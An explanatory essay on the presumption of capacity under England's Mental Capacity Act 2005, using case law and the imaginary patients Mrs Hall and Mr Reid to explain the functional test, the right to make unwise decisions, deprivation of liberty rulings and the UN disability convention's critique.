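# The presumption of capacity and the legal right to make unwise decisions

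## How the law tests whether a person can decide

In law, mental capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it needs to be made. An adult who has capacity may refuse an operation, give money away or live where she likes, and doctors, relatives and officials must accept her decision. If an adult lacks capacity, somebody else usually decides for her. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out the test for capacity in England and Wales. It covers people aged 16 and over and came fully into force in October 2007.

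Mrs Hall, an imaginary but ordinary patient, is 84 and has dementia. She fell in her kitchen, spent three weeks in hospital, and now wants to go home to a flat with steep stairs and a gas cooker that she has twice left on. Her daughter and the ward doctor want her to move into a care home. The legal question is whether Mrs Hall is able to decide where she lives. If she is, she may go home, even though nobody on the ward doubts that the flat is dangerous.

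### Status, outcome and function

Under what lawyers call the status approach, a legal system would decide her case by her diagnosis alone, on the grounds that people with dementia cannot make such decisions. Under an outcome approach, it would find that she lacks capacity because of what she chose, on the grounds that nobody of sound mind would go back to those stairs. A functional approach looks at how she reaches her decision, and whether she can understand what going home would involve and reason with that information.

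The Law Commission, the public body that recommends reforms to English law, had to choose between these approaches. According to its project page, *Mental Incapacity*, complaints from the Law Society and others prompted the review. A 1989 case, *Re F*, then drew public attention to the fact that English law had no procedure for another person, or even a court, to make a medical decision for an adult who was unable to make it herself. The Commission reported in 1995 (Law Com 231), and the Act carried out its recommendations ten years later.

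Baroness Hale set out the Commission's reasoning in *R v C* (2009), a criminal case in the House of Lords about sexual consent. The Commission thought the status approach was "quite out of tune" with the aim of letting people make every decision they can. Hale's own example was a 1956 law that made it an offence for a man to have sex outside marriage with any woman legally classed as a "defective". The law covered women who were capable of choosing a partner, but didn't cover women with other mental disorders who were incapable of choosing one. Status rules survive where a rough line is convenient, as with the voting age.

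The Commission said the outcome approach "penalises individuality and demands conformity at the expense of personal autonomy". According to *What is mental capacity?*, a 2011 post on the capacity law blog The Small Places, many people who answered the Commission's consultation in the 1990s believed that doctors were already using this approach, judging that patients lacked capacity whenever they refused the recommended treatment.

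The remaining option was a functional test, which had the strongest support among respondents and was already the form of most existing tests in English law. Unlike a rule based on diagnosis, it could also allow for people who can make some decisions but not others, or who can decide only on some days. The Commission admitted that a functional test "is not easy to define or to apply", and partly for that reason it recommended a second requirement, a link to some disorder of the mind or brain.

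### Five principles and four abilities

Section 1 of the Act contains five principles. Put in terms of Mrs Hall, they run as follows:

1. The ward must assume that she has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it.
2. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her, without success.
3. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise.
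4. If she lacks capacity, whoever acts or decides for her must do so in her best interests.
5. Before acting, that person must consider whether a course that restricts her rights and freedom less would achieve the purpose as effectively.

The help a person must be given to decide can be simple. The government's notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* mention a comfortable setting, or an expert who helps the person express their views. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the UK Supreme Court's leading judgment on the test, Lord Stephens held that a challenge to someone's capacity fails if the challenger cannot show that all practicable steps were taken to help.

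Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the information relevant to it, cannot retain that information, cannot use or weigh it in deciding, or cannot communicate the decision. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) call this a "functional" test because it concerns the process of deciding.

Parliament set a low threshold for several parts of the test. Mrs Hall understands the information if she can follow an explanation in simple words or pictures. She retains it if she remembers it for long enough to decide, even if she has forgotten the whole conversation by supper. She can communicate her decision by speech, signing or any other means. For this last requirement, the Law Commission had in mind patients with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost wholly paralysed.

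"Use or weigh" is the hardest of the four to apply. The Commission included it because some people understand what they are deciding but still cannot use that understanding to decide; its example was a person with anorexia who always decides not to eat. Baroness Hale, in the House of Lords, compared two patients whose cases came before the courts under the older law. A man with persecutory delusions refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg. His delusions might have stopped him from weighing what the doctors told him, but the court found that they had not. A woman refused a blood transfusion, knowing that she might die without it, because she believed that her blood was evil and that a transfusion would only give her more of it. The judge concluded that she could not use and weigh the information. Both patients had delusions and refused treatment that doctors thought vital, but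 only the woman's delusion affected her decision.

American clinicians commonly work from a similar list, which the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso drew from American case law and statutes in the 1980s: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. The list is a clinical guide, and each state has its own law. Reasoning covers much of the same ground as "use or weigh". Appreciation, which has no separate place in the English Act, means grasping that the information applies to oneself. A patient might accurately describe what dementia does but deny, against all the evidence, that she has it. English judges have reached a similar position by interpreting their existing terms broadly. In a 2007 case, Mr Justice Munby held that someone who does not believe a piece of information does not truly understand it and cannot use it. The Small Places points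 out an awkward consequence: a patient may have to accept her doctors' diagnosis before anyone will let her refuse treatment for it.

### What the person has to understand

Under section 3(4), "relevant information" includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way or another, or of failing to decide. For Mrs Hall, that includes the chance of another fall with nobody there at night, what daily life in the care home would be like, and what will happen if she makes no choice. The UK Supreme Court held that consequences for other people count too, so the risk the gas cooker poses to the neighbours is relevant, as well as the risk to her.

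The case of JB, the man at the centre of that judgment, shows how far the choice of information can decide the result. He was 38, with autism and brain damage from severe epilepsy, and he badly wanted to find a woman to have sex with. He understood the mechanics of sex, the risks of pregnancy and disease, and his own right to refuse. He did not understand that a woman has to go on consenting throughout, and he told a psychologist that once she had said yes, she could not change her mind. The first judge asked whether JB could *consent to* sexual relations and declared that he could. The Court of Appeal asked whether he could decide to *engage in* them. This made the other person's consent part of what he had to understand, so the court set the declaration aside, and the Supreme Court agreed. The result changed because the courts asked a different question, while JB's understanding stayed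 the same. Allan Norman, a social worker writing on The Small Places, had argued years earlier that whoever controls the question has "significant control over the answer".

Lord Stephens limited what an assessor, the person who judges capacity, may demand. The person being assessed does not have to foresee more consequences, or analyse the decision more finely, than people of full capacity ordinarily would. Mrs Hall, for example, need not draw up a table of risks before moving house, because few people do. Without this limit, an assessor could make anybody fail by continuing to add to the list of relevant facts.

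Capacity is assessed for one decision at one time. Mrs Hall may be able to choose between the flat and the care home but unable to decide the terms on which to sell the flat. If an infection has left her confused on Monday, she may be clear-headed again by Friday, so the assessor must consider whether the decision could wait. Courts often have to look further ahead because they are ruling on how someone will live for months or years, but they qualify the ruling where there is evidence that capacity fluctuates. They can also define a decision as one about a particular person. Lord Stephens gave the example of a long-standing couple, one of whom develops dementia. The question may then be whether that person can decide about sex with their partner, which is easier to understand than a decision about sex with anyone.

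### "Because of"

Under section 2(1) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity only if she is unable to decide and the inability is "because of" an impairment of her mind or brain, or a disturbance in the way it works. The cause may be temporary. Coventry City Council's guide for residents, *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, lists illness, disability, drugs and alcohol as possible causes. A person's age or appearance is not enough to establish a lack of capacity, nor is a condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions.

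The Law Commission had hesitated over this requirement. Critics told it that a medical threshold would stigmatise people, add nothing to the moral question and bring back the status approach. The Commission kept the requirement because it feared that the functional test alone would catch "large numbers of people who make unusual or unwise decisions". The requirement therefore protects eccentric people, but it also means that only people with a diagnosis can have their decisions challenged in this way. According to Bartlett's *Towards the Next Generation of Law* (2022), the suggestion that capacity law might be inherently discriminatory has developed entirely since the Commission reported.

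*PC & NC v City of York Council* (2013), a summary by the barristers of 39 Essex Chambers, covers a 2013 Court of Appeal case about how close the link must be between a person's impairment and their inability to decide. PC, a woman with a learning disability, had married NC in 2006 while he was in prison for serious sexual offences. She believed him innocent. As his release approached, the local authority went to court to stop the couple living together. The trial judge accepted that she could make almost every other decision, including the decision to marry, but found that she could not understand or weigh the risk her husband posed. He said this inability "significantly relates" to her impairment.

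The Court of Appeal overturned the judge's decision on both parts of the test. Since PC was able to decide to marry this man, the judge needed clear evidence that she was unable to decide to live with him, and he had none. He had also found only that her inability "significantly relates" to her impairment, whereas the statute requires it to be "because of" the impairment. Lord Justice McFarlane thought the judge had gone wrong by considering the questions in the wrong order. An assessor who first finds an impairment and then a bad decision tends to assume that one explains the other. All the professionals thought that PC was being extremely unwise. The court left the decision to her, and Lord Justice Lewison expressed the hope "that everything turns out well in the end".

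Assessors had often followed the order that McFarlane distrusted. The official code of practice described a "two-stage test", and they commonly treated the diagnosis as the first stage. In *JB* the UK Supreme Court reversed this order. The assessor first asks whether the person is unable to make the decision and, only if she is, whether an impairment is the cause. On Mrs Hall's ward, the assessor would therefore start by setting her dementia aside. If she then cannot follow the discussion, the cause may be the dementia, or it may be that her hearing aid is at home.

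### Proof, and what follows from a finding

Anyone who claims that a person lacks capacity must prove it on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. People who know the law well can get this backwards. A 2012 post on The Small Places described an older woman with dementia as free to stay in her flat "as long as she can demonstrate" capacity. She does not have to demonstrate it, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, the decision remains hers.

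If the people involved cannot agree, the case can go to the Court of Protection, a specialist court that decides whether a person lacks capacity and, if so, what should happen in her best interests. The court deals with both money and welfare. Weston's *Managing mental incapacity in the 20th century* describes its caseload as growing rapidly. No court or relative can consent to sex or marriage on another person's behalf, so for someone like JB, a finding of incapacity means that he is not allowed to have sexual relations at all.

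Anyone who makes a decision under the Act for a person who lacks capacity must act in that person's best interests, which include more than medical benefit. According to Cheshire East Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the decision-maker should consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and the views of those close to her. If Mrs Hall had no family or friends, an independent advocate would have to be involved before she moved into a care home for more than eight weeks, as East Sussex County Council's *A guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains. She would therefore not automatically go to the care home if she were found to lack capacity. She has said all along that she wants her own flat, and ward staff would have to consider whether visiting carers and a disconnected gas supply could make it safe enough.

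## The presumption of capacity and whether it should be rebuttable

Ward staff have to treat Mrs Hall as able to choose between her flat and the care home until somebody proves that she cannot. This presumption is rebuttable, which means that evidence can displace it. Other presumptions are conclusive. English criminal law, for instance, presumes that a child under ten cannot commit a crime, and no evidence about the particular child can change that.

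The presumption of capacity determines who has the burden of proof and who wins if the evidence is inconclusive, but it is not itself evidence about Mrs Hall. Suppose the ward doctor has notes of three conversations in which she could not say why she was in hospital. Her solicitor may attack the notes, or call a neighbour who found her lucid, but he cannot count the presumption as further evidence in her favour. The court weighs the evidence for itself and may reject the only expert opinion it has. Solicitors Journal's *London Borough of Camden v BW* describes a 2026 case about a 27-year-old autistic woman with a history of psychiatric detention, prison and exploitation. An experienced psychiatrist had assessed her, and no other expert contradicted him. But he had not explored with her one consequence, the loss of her placement, and the court found that this omission was enough to undermine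 his assessment.

The presumption of capacity still allows inquiry, just as the presumption of innocence allows police to investigate a suspect. But nobody should test a person's capacity without a reason. The official code of practice under the Act lists the usual reasons: the person's behaviour or circumstances, a concern that somebody else has raised, or an earlier finding that an impairment left the person unable to make other decisions.

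### Why testing waits for a reason to doubt

Testing everybody could wrongly label many capable people as lacking capacity, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 adults cannot make a particular decision, and that an assessor detects 90% of the people who lack capacity but wrongly fails 10% of those who have it. She would fail 45 of the 50 people who cannot decide and 95 of the 950 who can. Of the 140 people she fails, about two-thirds would therefore be capable of making the decision.

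Suppose the same assessor now sees 1,000 people whom somebody already has good reason to worry about, so that 40% of them lack capacity. A much smaller share of her findings of incapacity will be wrong, even though she is no more accurate than before.

| Illustrative figures, per 1,000 adults | 5% lack capacity | 40% lack capacity |
|---|---|---|
| People who lack capacity | 50 | 400 |
| Of these, the assessor fails | 45 | 360 |
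| Capable people the assessor wrongly fails | 95 | 60 |
| Everyone the assessor fails | 140 | 420 |
| Share of those failed who are capable | 68% | 14% |

If *p* is the share of people who lack capacity, *d* the rate at which the assessor detects them and *f* the rate at which she wrongly fails people who have capacity, then the share of failed people who are capable is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]. For this assessor, that share is exactly one half when *p* is 10%. In a group where fewer than one person in ten lacks capacity, a failed assessment from her would not on its own meet the legal requirement that incapacity be more likely than not.

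In real assessments, nobody knows the assessor's true error rates, and the people who give cause for doubt are often the hardest to judge. If the assessor wrongly failed 30% of the capable people in the second group, 180 of the 540 people she failed would be capable, or one in three. The calculation also depends on the reason for doubt being related to incapacity. Disagreeing with the doctor doesn't identify a group with a high rate of incapacity. If staff on a ward question capacity only when a patient disagrees, they bring back the outcome approach, because patients who agree are never tested.

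### The presumption as an excuse for doing nothing

On the same figures, an official who assesses nobody in the first group leaves 50 people to make decisions they lack the capacity to make, and spares 95 from being wrongly found to lack capacity. In the second group, assessing nobody leaves 400 such people without protection and spares 60 from a wrongful finding.

*Mental Capacity Act 2005: post-legislative scrutiny*, a House of Lords select committee report published in March 2014, found that people working in care widely misunderstood the presumption and sometimes used it to justify poor care or no intervention. Some struggled to apply it, while others, according to evidence the committee heard, deliberately misused it to avoid taking responsibility for a vulnerable adult. The committee also found the opposite problem, a culture of paternalism in health care and of risk aversion in social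 care. Both problems can occur in the same place, because overriding a patient and leaving her alone can each be easier for busy staff.

Twelve years later the Court of Appeal dealt with a council that had relied on the presumption in this way. The claimant in *TDB v London Borough of Haringey* (2026), T, was a 25-year-old man with autism and ADHD. He had had a traumatic childhood, harmed himself, had a history of offending and struggled to understand sex and relationships. In December 2024 Haringey completed an assessment of his needs under the Care Act 2014, which governs the social care that councils in England must provide. The assessment recorded that T "lacks capacity" to understand relationships and their boundaries. According to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq, Haringey took this from the agency that ran his placement and did not assess his capacity itself. When T's mother challenged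 the needs assessment on his behalf, the council answered that it had to presume he had capacity.

Haringey had recorded that T lacked capacity but argued that it did not need to find out whether this was true. The first judge accepted the argument. Local Government Lawyer's *Judge rejects challenge to lawfulness of Care Act assessment* reported that he rejected every ground of the claim in August 2025 and said he had seen nothing to suggest any cause for concern about T's capacity.

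The Court of Appeal reversed him. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026), a post on the barrister Alex Ruck Keene's website, reproduces the main passages of the judgment. Lord Justice Baker held that when a council is assessing someone's care needs and there is reason to doubt that person's capacity, an appropriately qualified professional must assess their capacity before the council completes the needs assessment. The court quashed what Haringey had done and found that the council's failure to obtain psychological or psychiatric expertise was irrational.

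Baker's reasons came mostly from the Care Act. Councils must start by assuming that a person is the best judge of his own well-being, and must consider how much control he has over his daily life. They can do neither properly without knowing which decisions he can make. They must also respect an adult's refusal to have his needs assessed, but only if he has the capacity to refuse. If a council could rely on the presumption alone, a man who did not understand the offer of help could lose it by saying no. The mental health charity Mind gave the court evidence about poor practice elsewhere, which Baker called "concerning". He accepted that his ruling might mean extra work and some extra cost for councils.

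The ruling binds councils carrying out Care Act assessments. Mental Capacity Law and Policy considers Baker's observations equally relevant to other professionals whose duties depend on whether someone can decide. That seems right, since a hospital that discharges a confused patient because "we have to presume capacity" is making the same argument as Haringey.

### What survives a finding of incapacity

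A person's own view still counts after the presumption of capacity has been rebutted. The leading example is *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), which Mental Capacity Law and Policy describes at length. Mr B was 73 and had heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary for many years. He also had diabetes and a foot ulcer, and infection had reached the bone. He refused an amputation, although he would die within days without it and, on a very tentative estimate, might live about three years with it.

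Mr Justice Peter Jackson found that Mr B could not weigh the medical evidence and lacked capacity to decide. The hospital trust argued that the wishes of a person without capacity carry less weight in principle than those of a person with it. The judge agreed only in the narrow sense that a refusal by a patient with capacity is decisive, so the court does not consider best interests. When the court does consider them, he held, there is "no theoretical limit" to the weight that a person's wishes, beliefs and values may carry, and they may also carry none. He also said that a finding that a person lacks capacity "is not an 'off-switch' for his rights and freedoms".

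The judge's reasoning was partly about equality. The trust and the Official Solicitor, who represents people unable to conduct their own cases, both accepted that a capable patient could quite reasonably refuse this operation. The judge thought it wrong that Mr B should lose that option because he could not reason his way to it. When he visited Mr B in hospital, Mr B told him that he was not afraid of dying and did not want to be interfered with. The judge concluded that forcing the operation on him would mean fighting him, when others had a legal role to fight on his behalf. Mr B therefore avoided amputation even though he lacked the capacity that had allowed the man with the gangrenous leg in the older case to avoid it.

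But he did so because one judge gave his wishes great weight. Section 4 of the Act, which governs best interests, lists the person's wishes among several matters to consider and doesn't rank them. Ruck Keene admired the decision but thought the judge was too content with the statute. He wrote that in everyday practice the lack of ranking routinely leads people to undervalue what the person wants. The Law Commission had provisionally proposed that decision-makers should follow a person's wishes unless they had good reason not to. Northern Ireland's legislators were then considering a bill that required "special regard" for the person's wishes.

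### Consent without capacity

In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court gave the wishes of people without capacity a different kind of legal effect. The case concerned Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects physical liberty. When the state is responsible for confining someone, it must follow a procedure laid down by law, and the person is entitled to a speedy court review. A confinement is not a deprivation of liberty under Article 5 if the person has validly consented to it.

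Since the *Cheshire West* case in 2014, British courts had applied an "acid test" to people who lacked capacity to decide where to live. Such a person was deprived of her liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave, even in a pleasant home where she was happy. Her agreement made no difference, because lawyers took the case to mean that nobody without capacity could validly consent. According to the National Mental Capacity Forum, applications under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, the authorisation scheme for care homes and hospitals, rose from under 20,000 a year to over 350,000 in 2023–24, and the authorities that handle them could not keep up.

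Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue a revised code of practice, under which people without capacity could consent to their living arrangements by expressing wishes and feelings that went beyond mere acquiescence. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the Supreme Court whether the minister had the power to do so. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) records a unanimous answer that he did, because the revised code would not be incompatible with Article 5. The seven justices overruled *Cheshire West* and made two points of general importance:

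- Whether someone has been deprived of liberty depends on the whole of her situation, including how long the restrictions last, how they affect her, what they are for, how normal the setting is and whether she objects. The acid test alone is not enough.
- "Valid consent" under Article 5 is a separate idea from capacity in domestic law. Someone may lack capacity to decide on her care and residence but have enough basic awareness of her arrangements to know whether she is happy with them, and to communicate it. Others may then treat her as able to give or withhold consent by expressing her wishes and feelings. If there is serious doubt about what she feels, they must not infer consent.

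Suppose Mrs Hall turns out to lack capacity and moves to a care home with a keypad on the front door. If she knows roughly where she is and says she likes it, she may have consented for the purposes of Article 5, in which case the article doesn't require anyone to authorise or review her confinement. If she asks every afternoon to go home, she has withheld consent, and the safeguards apply if the restrictions are severe enough. They entitle her to a review of her confinement, but not to leave. Even if she consents, someone else decides where she lives and must act in her best interests.

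The ruling takes seriously what people without capacity say about their own lives, but those who say yes lose an independent check. In *The Discipline of Reasons*, Wells (2026) objects that the court has arguably permitted a breach of the constitutional guarantee, first made in Magna Carta, that nobody may be detained except by the law of the land. A resident's contentment may also reflect what she has grown used to, or what she thinks the staff want to hear. The court guards against this by not allowing consent to be inferred in cases of serious doubt, but this works only if someone notices the doubt.

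Another worry is that the justices may have misread the European case law. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Overhauls Deprivation Of Liberty Test In Landmark Judgment* points out that the ruling cannot be appealed to the European court in Strasbourg, because it came from a reference and had no individual claimant. Nine days after the ruling, the Strasbourg court decided *CP v Spain*, about a woman whom a judge had ordered into hospital to give birth. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) shows that the European judges looked at a range of factors, much as the Supreme Court had said they do. That supports the Supreme Court's reading on the range of factors but leaves its reading on consent open, since the case did not depend on whether someone without capacity could consent.

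Lower courts have so far been cautious about inferring consent and inconsistent about what counts as confinement. In *Oxfordshire County Council v P*, a woman with a learning disability lived behind locked external doors with 35 hours a week of one-to-one support. She had told different people different things about where she wanted to live, so the judge did not infer that she consented. *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026), a survey of the new cases by the law firm Weightmans, reports that the judge found her placement "clearly" a deprivation of liberty. 39 Essex Chambers found this hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's ruling, because the Court had said that one of the people in *Cheshire West*, whose circumstances looked more restrictive, was not deprived of her liberty.

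Solicitors Journal's *Re BM (Deprivation of Liberty)* reports a case with heavier restrictions but the opposite outcome. BM, an autistic 16-year-old boy with a severe learning disability, lived with locked doors and windows and had at least three staff with him at all times. Staff had physically restrained him three times in three months. Judge Burrows called the case finely balanced but decided that the arrangements were intensive disability support, not confinement. He would not have found that BM consented to them. BM regarded the placement as home, sought out his carers and came back willingly after seeing his family, but he did not understand the restrictions, and the judge held that consent means more than contentment or compliance. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* describes an earlier case in which he took a similar view of a 25-year-old man. The man could express preferences and emotions,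 but the evidence did not show that he understood his arrangements well enough to consent to them.

On this reading, a person has to pass a second test of understanding, easier than the test for capacity, before her "yes" counts. In its own summary, the Supreme Court refers to knowing and communicating whether one is happy, which sounds less demanding, and later courts will have to decide which standard applies. Judge Burrows has also begun to work out what protection people should have when Article 5 does not apply to them. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) reports a decision in which he considered the right of twin sisters in that position to respect for their private and family life.

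### The case against any rebuttable presumption

Some critics reject this whole approach. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the United Kingdom ratified in 2009, requires states to recognise that disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity here means the standing to hold rights and to have one's decisions recognised in law, which is different from the mental ability to decide. In *General Comment No. 1* (2014), the committee of experts that monitors the treaty concluded that the article bars states from using a functional test to deny anyone legal capacity.

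The committee gave two reasons for rejecting functional tests of capacity. The first is that authorities discriminate by applying them only to disabled people. English law is open to this objection because it requires an impairment before someone can be found to lack capacity. The second is that using such a test means assuming an assessor can accurately judge how another person's mind works, and then taking away a basic right from anyone who fails.

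A more accurate assessor would answer only part of the committee's objection. In the calculation above, the harm was to the 95 capable people whom the assessor wrongly failed, but the committee also objects to what happens to the other 45. It holds that difficulty in reasoning justifies giving someone help but never justifies removing her authority over her own life.

The committee would therefore have states abolish substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for a person based on his view of her best interests, and replace it with supported decision-making. Mrs Hall might choose a friend to sit with her, go through the two options as often as she needed, and make sure the ward heard her answer. The decision would be hers however she reached it. States may not keep guardianship alongside this support. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, those acting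 for her must follow the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences rather than her best interests.

Psychiatrists have been among the sharpest critics of the committee's reading. Freeman, Kolappa and colleagues (2015) argued in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* that it threatened other rights of people with mental disabilities, including the rights to health, liberty and life. If nobody may treat a psychotic patient against his stated wishes, he may go without treatment he would want when well. He may also end up in prison, because the committee also opposed diverting defendants out of the criminal courts on grounds of mental disorder.

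The psychiatrist George Szmukler proposed a position between the two in a 2019 article in *World Psychiatry*. The treaty mentions both "will" and "preferences", and he took them to mean different things. A person's will consists of her deep and lasting commitments, while her preferences are what she wants at the moment. The two usually agree, but they can conflict. Suppose an infection has left Mrs Hall delirious and convinced that the nurses are poisoning her, so she refuses antibiotics that she has always taken without complaint. Her preference that day conflicts with her will, and on Szmukler's view those treating her should follow her will.

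His proposal explains why overriding her could be a form of respect. But it again relies on an assessor, who has to judge that Monday's refusal is not what Mrs Hall really wants and may be wrong in the ways that worried the committee. Mr B's case shows how hard that judgment can be. He had held his religious beliefs for many years, and the judge called them an intrinsic part of who he was, but another observer could have attributed them to his illness.

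Lawyers have mostly disputed the committee's reading of the treaty. Article 12 calls for safeguards that respect a person's "rights, will and preferences" and does not mention abolishing substitute decisions. The Essex Autonomy Project, a research group at the University of Essex, concluded in *Achieving CRPD Compliance* (2014) that the treaty does not require abolition. But the group found that the English Act breaches the treaty by tying incapacity to impairment and by giving people's wishes too little weight in best-interests decisions. Mental Capacity Law and Policy agrees on the second point. When Australia and Canada ratified the treaty, they declared that they understood it to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances.

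The committee's general comments do not bind states, and Parliament has never made the treaty part of domestic law, so English judges still apply the functional test. In 2017 the committee told the United Kingdom to abolish substitute decision-making, but the government has not done so. The 39 Essex Chambers *Mental Capacity Report* (October 2025) described the treaty and the United Kingdom as "in a stand-off".

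The two camps are closest on the patient in a coma. She cannot express a preference, so both accept that someone else must act for her, and they disagree only about whether that person should be guided by her interests or by a best guess at her wishes. They are furthest apart on the person who says clearly what she wants, but whose reasons rest on a delusion or a plain failure to understand. If the presumption cannot be rebutted, her decision stands, with whatever help she will accept. The English Act allows others to overrule her, though after *Wye Valley* they need a better reason than the finding of incapacity.

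### Ireland and Peru

Ireland has kept the rebuttable presumption but changed much of the law around it. The Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 came into force in April 2023 and ended new admissions of adults to wardship. Under that system, which was based on an 1871 lunacy statute, a court took over all of a person's affairs. The Irish test of capacity is functional, much like the English one, but it requires no diagnosis, which removes one of the committee's grounds for calling such tests discriminatory.

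Irish law then offers support in steps. A person who needs some help can appoint an assistant, who explains information but has no power to decide. Someone who needs more can appoint a co-decision-maker and make certain decisions jointly with them. If neither is enough, a court can appoint a representative to decide for the person, and the representative must give effect to the person's will and preferences as far as is practicable. This last step is still substitute decision-making, which Ireland declared it understood Article 12 to permit when it ratified the treaty in 2018.

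Peru went much further in September 2018, when Legislative Decree 1384 recognised the full legal capacity of all disabled adults and abolished guardianship on grounds of disability. A Peruvian with a severe learning disability may now marry, sign a contract or make a will without first passing a test of understanding, and may choose whether to have a supporter. A judge can impose a supporter only in exceptional cases, where a person cannot express her will even after real efforts to find out what it is. That supporter does much of what a guardian used to do, but must follow the best interpretation of her wishes, drawing on her life history, rather than his own view of what would be good for her. The reformed civil code still restricts the legal capacity of some adults, including habitual drunkards, spendthrifts and people in a coma who had not already named a supporter.

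## Why the law protects unwise decisions

Section 1(4) of the Act forbids anyone to treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". The word "merely" means that assessors may still consider what a person chooses. Suppose Mrs Hall, who has been careful with money all her life, offers her savings to a man she met that morning. Her daughter may fairly wonder whether she understands what she is doing, and the offer gives an assessor a reason to find out. But if she knows how much she is giving away and what she will have left to live on, and can weigh this in deciding, the foolishness of the gift does not show that she lacks capacity.

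The Act does not define "unwise". No definition is needed, because showing that Mrs Hall's decision is bad gives nobody any power over her.

### From *Re T* to *Heart of England v JB*

The rule is older than the Act. Its best-known statement comes from the Court of Appeal's *Re T* (1992), a case about a woman of about 20 who was 34 weeks pregnant and had pneumonia after a road accident. While on strong painkillers, she told hospital staff she did not want a blood transfusion. Her baby was stillborn, her condition worsened, and by the time she needed blood she was unconscious. Lord Donaldson held that an adult with capacity has an absolute right to refuse treatment, whether her reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". He relied on the 1985 House of Lords case *Sidaway*.

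The judges nevertheless allowed the hospital to give Miss T blood, because they found that she had never validly refused it. She had raised the subject only after spending time alone with her mother, a devout Jehovah's Witness, and a doctor had falsely reassured her about substitutes for blood. Lord Donaldson said that any doubt about whether a patient has really exercised her right should be resolved in favour of preserving life. He also said that an unusual choice is relevant only if there are other reasons to question the patient's capacity, in which case it may "tip the balance".

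A doctor who ignores a valid refusal commits a civil wrong and possibly a crime. The Court of Appeal discussed a Canadian case in which a Jehovah's Witness won $20,000 from the doctor who had saved her life with a transfusion. Lord Justice Staughton doubted that an English court would award so much, but thought the doctor would still be liable.

Refusing life-saving treatment often leads staff to question a patient's capacity. In *Unwise decisions*, a note for hospital staff, Wheeler (2016) explains that clinicians may take such a refusal as a sign that the patient cannot have understood or weighed what they told her. He calls the instinct behind this humane but warns against acting on it, citing *King's College Hospital v C* (2015), in which the court found that a woman who refused a few weeks of life-saving dialysis had capacity.

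The Court of Protection's *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB* (2014) shows how easily the instinct can affect an assessment. JB was a 62-year-old woman with paranoid schizophrenia and diabetes. Her gangrenous right foot had dried out and come off, and surgeons wanted to amputate part of the leg to close the wound. She sometimes agreed and sometimes refused. One clinical psychologist assessed her in the morning and again in the afternoon, and reached opposite conclusions.

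Mr Justice Peter Jackson, who later decided Mr B's case, held that JB had capacity. He said that judging a patient's capacity by whether she accepts medical advice would "allow the tail of welfare to wag the dog of capacity". He saw a danger that doctors would regard JB as capable only when she followed their advice. One surgeon had written of a "window of opportunity" now that she had become cooperative and consented. Her community psychiatrist had treated her rejection of an amputation through the knee as evidence of incapacity. By the time the psychiatrist gave evidence, the hospital had abandoned that operation and was recommending an amputation below the knee.

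The hospital also relied on oddities in JB's reasoning. For example, she had agreed to antibiotics through a drip but refused to let anyone insert the tube. The judge would not infer incapacity from isolated eccentricities like this. People whose capacity nobody questions also put off hard decisions and play down risks, and he said that assessors should not ask more of JB than of them. The following year, in Mr B's case, he restated the right to refuse treatment "regardless of the wisdom or consequences" (UK Human Rights Blog, 2015).

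### Why a right to decide has to include mistakes

If the law let people make only correct decisions, someone else would have to judge which decisions were correct. Mrs Hall could go home only if that person thought it was the right choice. That person's view would decide the outcome whether or not she agreed with it, so she would have no real say.

The law gives Mrs Hall what philosophers call content-independent authority, meaning that others must accept her decision because it is hers, whatever she decides. A court order similarly binds the parties, even if the judge has made a mistake, until a higher court sets it aside. In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016), Cholbi writes that we should treat another person's will as authoritative "for no other reason than that it is her will". The functional test fits this idea because it settles whether the decision is hers to make without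 requiring her to decide well.

But this shows only that a right to decide must cover some mistakes. If Parliament let adults make any decision except one that would kill them for no good reason, they would still have plenty to decide. Whether the law should also protect such fatal decisions depends on why it lets people decide for themselves.

Mr Reid, another imaginary patient, is an especially hard case. He is 50 and has a blood infection that a week of tablets would almost certainly cure. Without them he will die, and he can explain this accurately. He has no mental disorder and no religious objection, and he enjoys his life. The only reason he gives for refusing is that he doesn't take tablets. His doctors may argue with him for as long as he will listen, but English law does not let them treat him against his will.

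### Knowing one's own interests

The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the most familiar reason for not interfering with people's decisions. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that each person cares about his own well-being more than anyone else does, and knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Whoever overrules him has to rely on general assumptions about what is good for people, which may be false, or may be true of most people but not of him. So if we want people's lives to go well, we should usually let them decide for themselves.

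This argument is strongest where a decision depends on what an outcome would be like to live with. JB's surgeons knew more than she did about infection, but she was a better judge of how much a shorter leg would matter to her. The argument is weak for Mr Reid. His doctor knows more about the infection, and Mr Reid has mentioned nothing about his life that would make an early death good for him. He might have a private reason, but the doctor could be nearly certain that the tablets would leave him better off.

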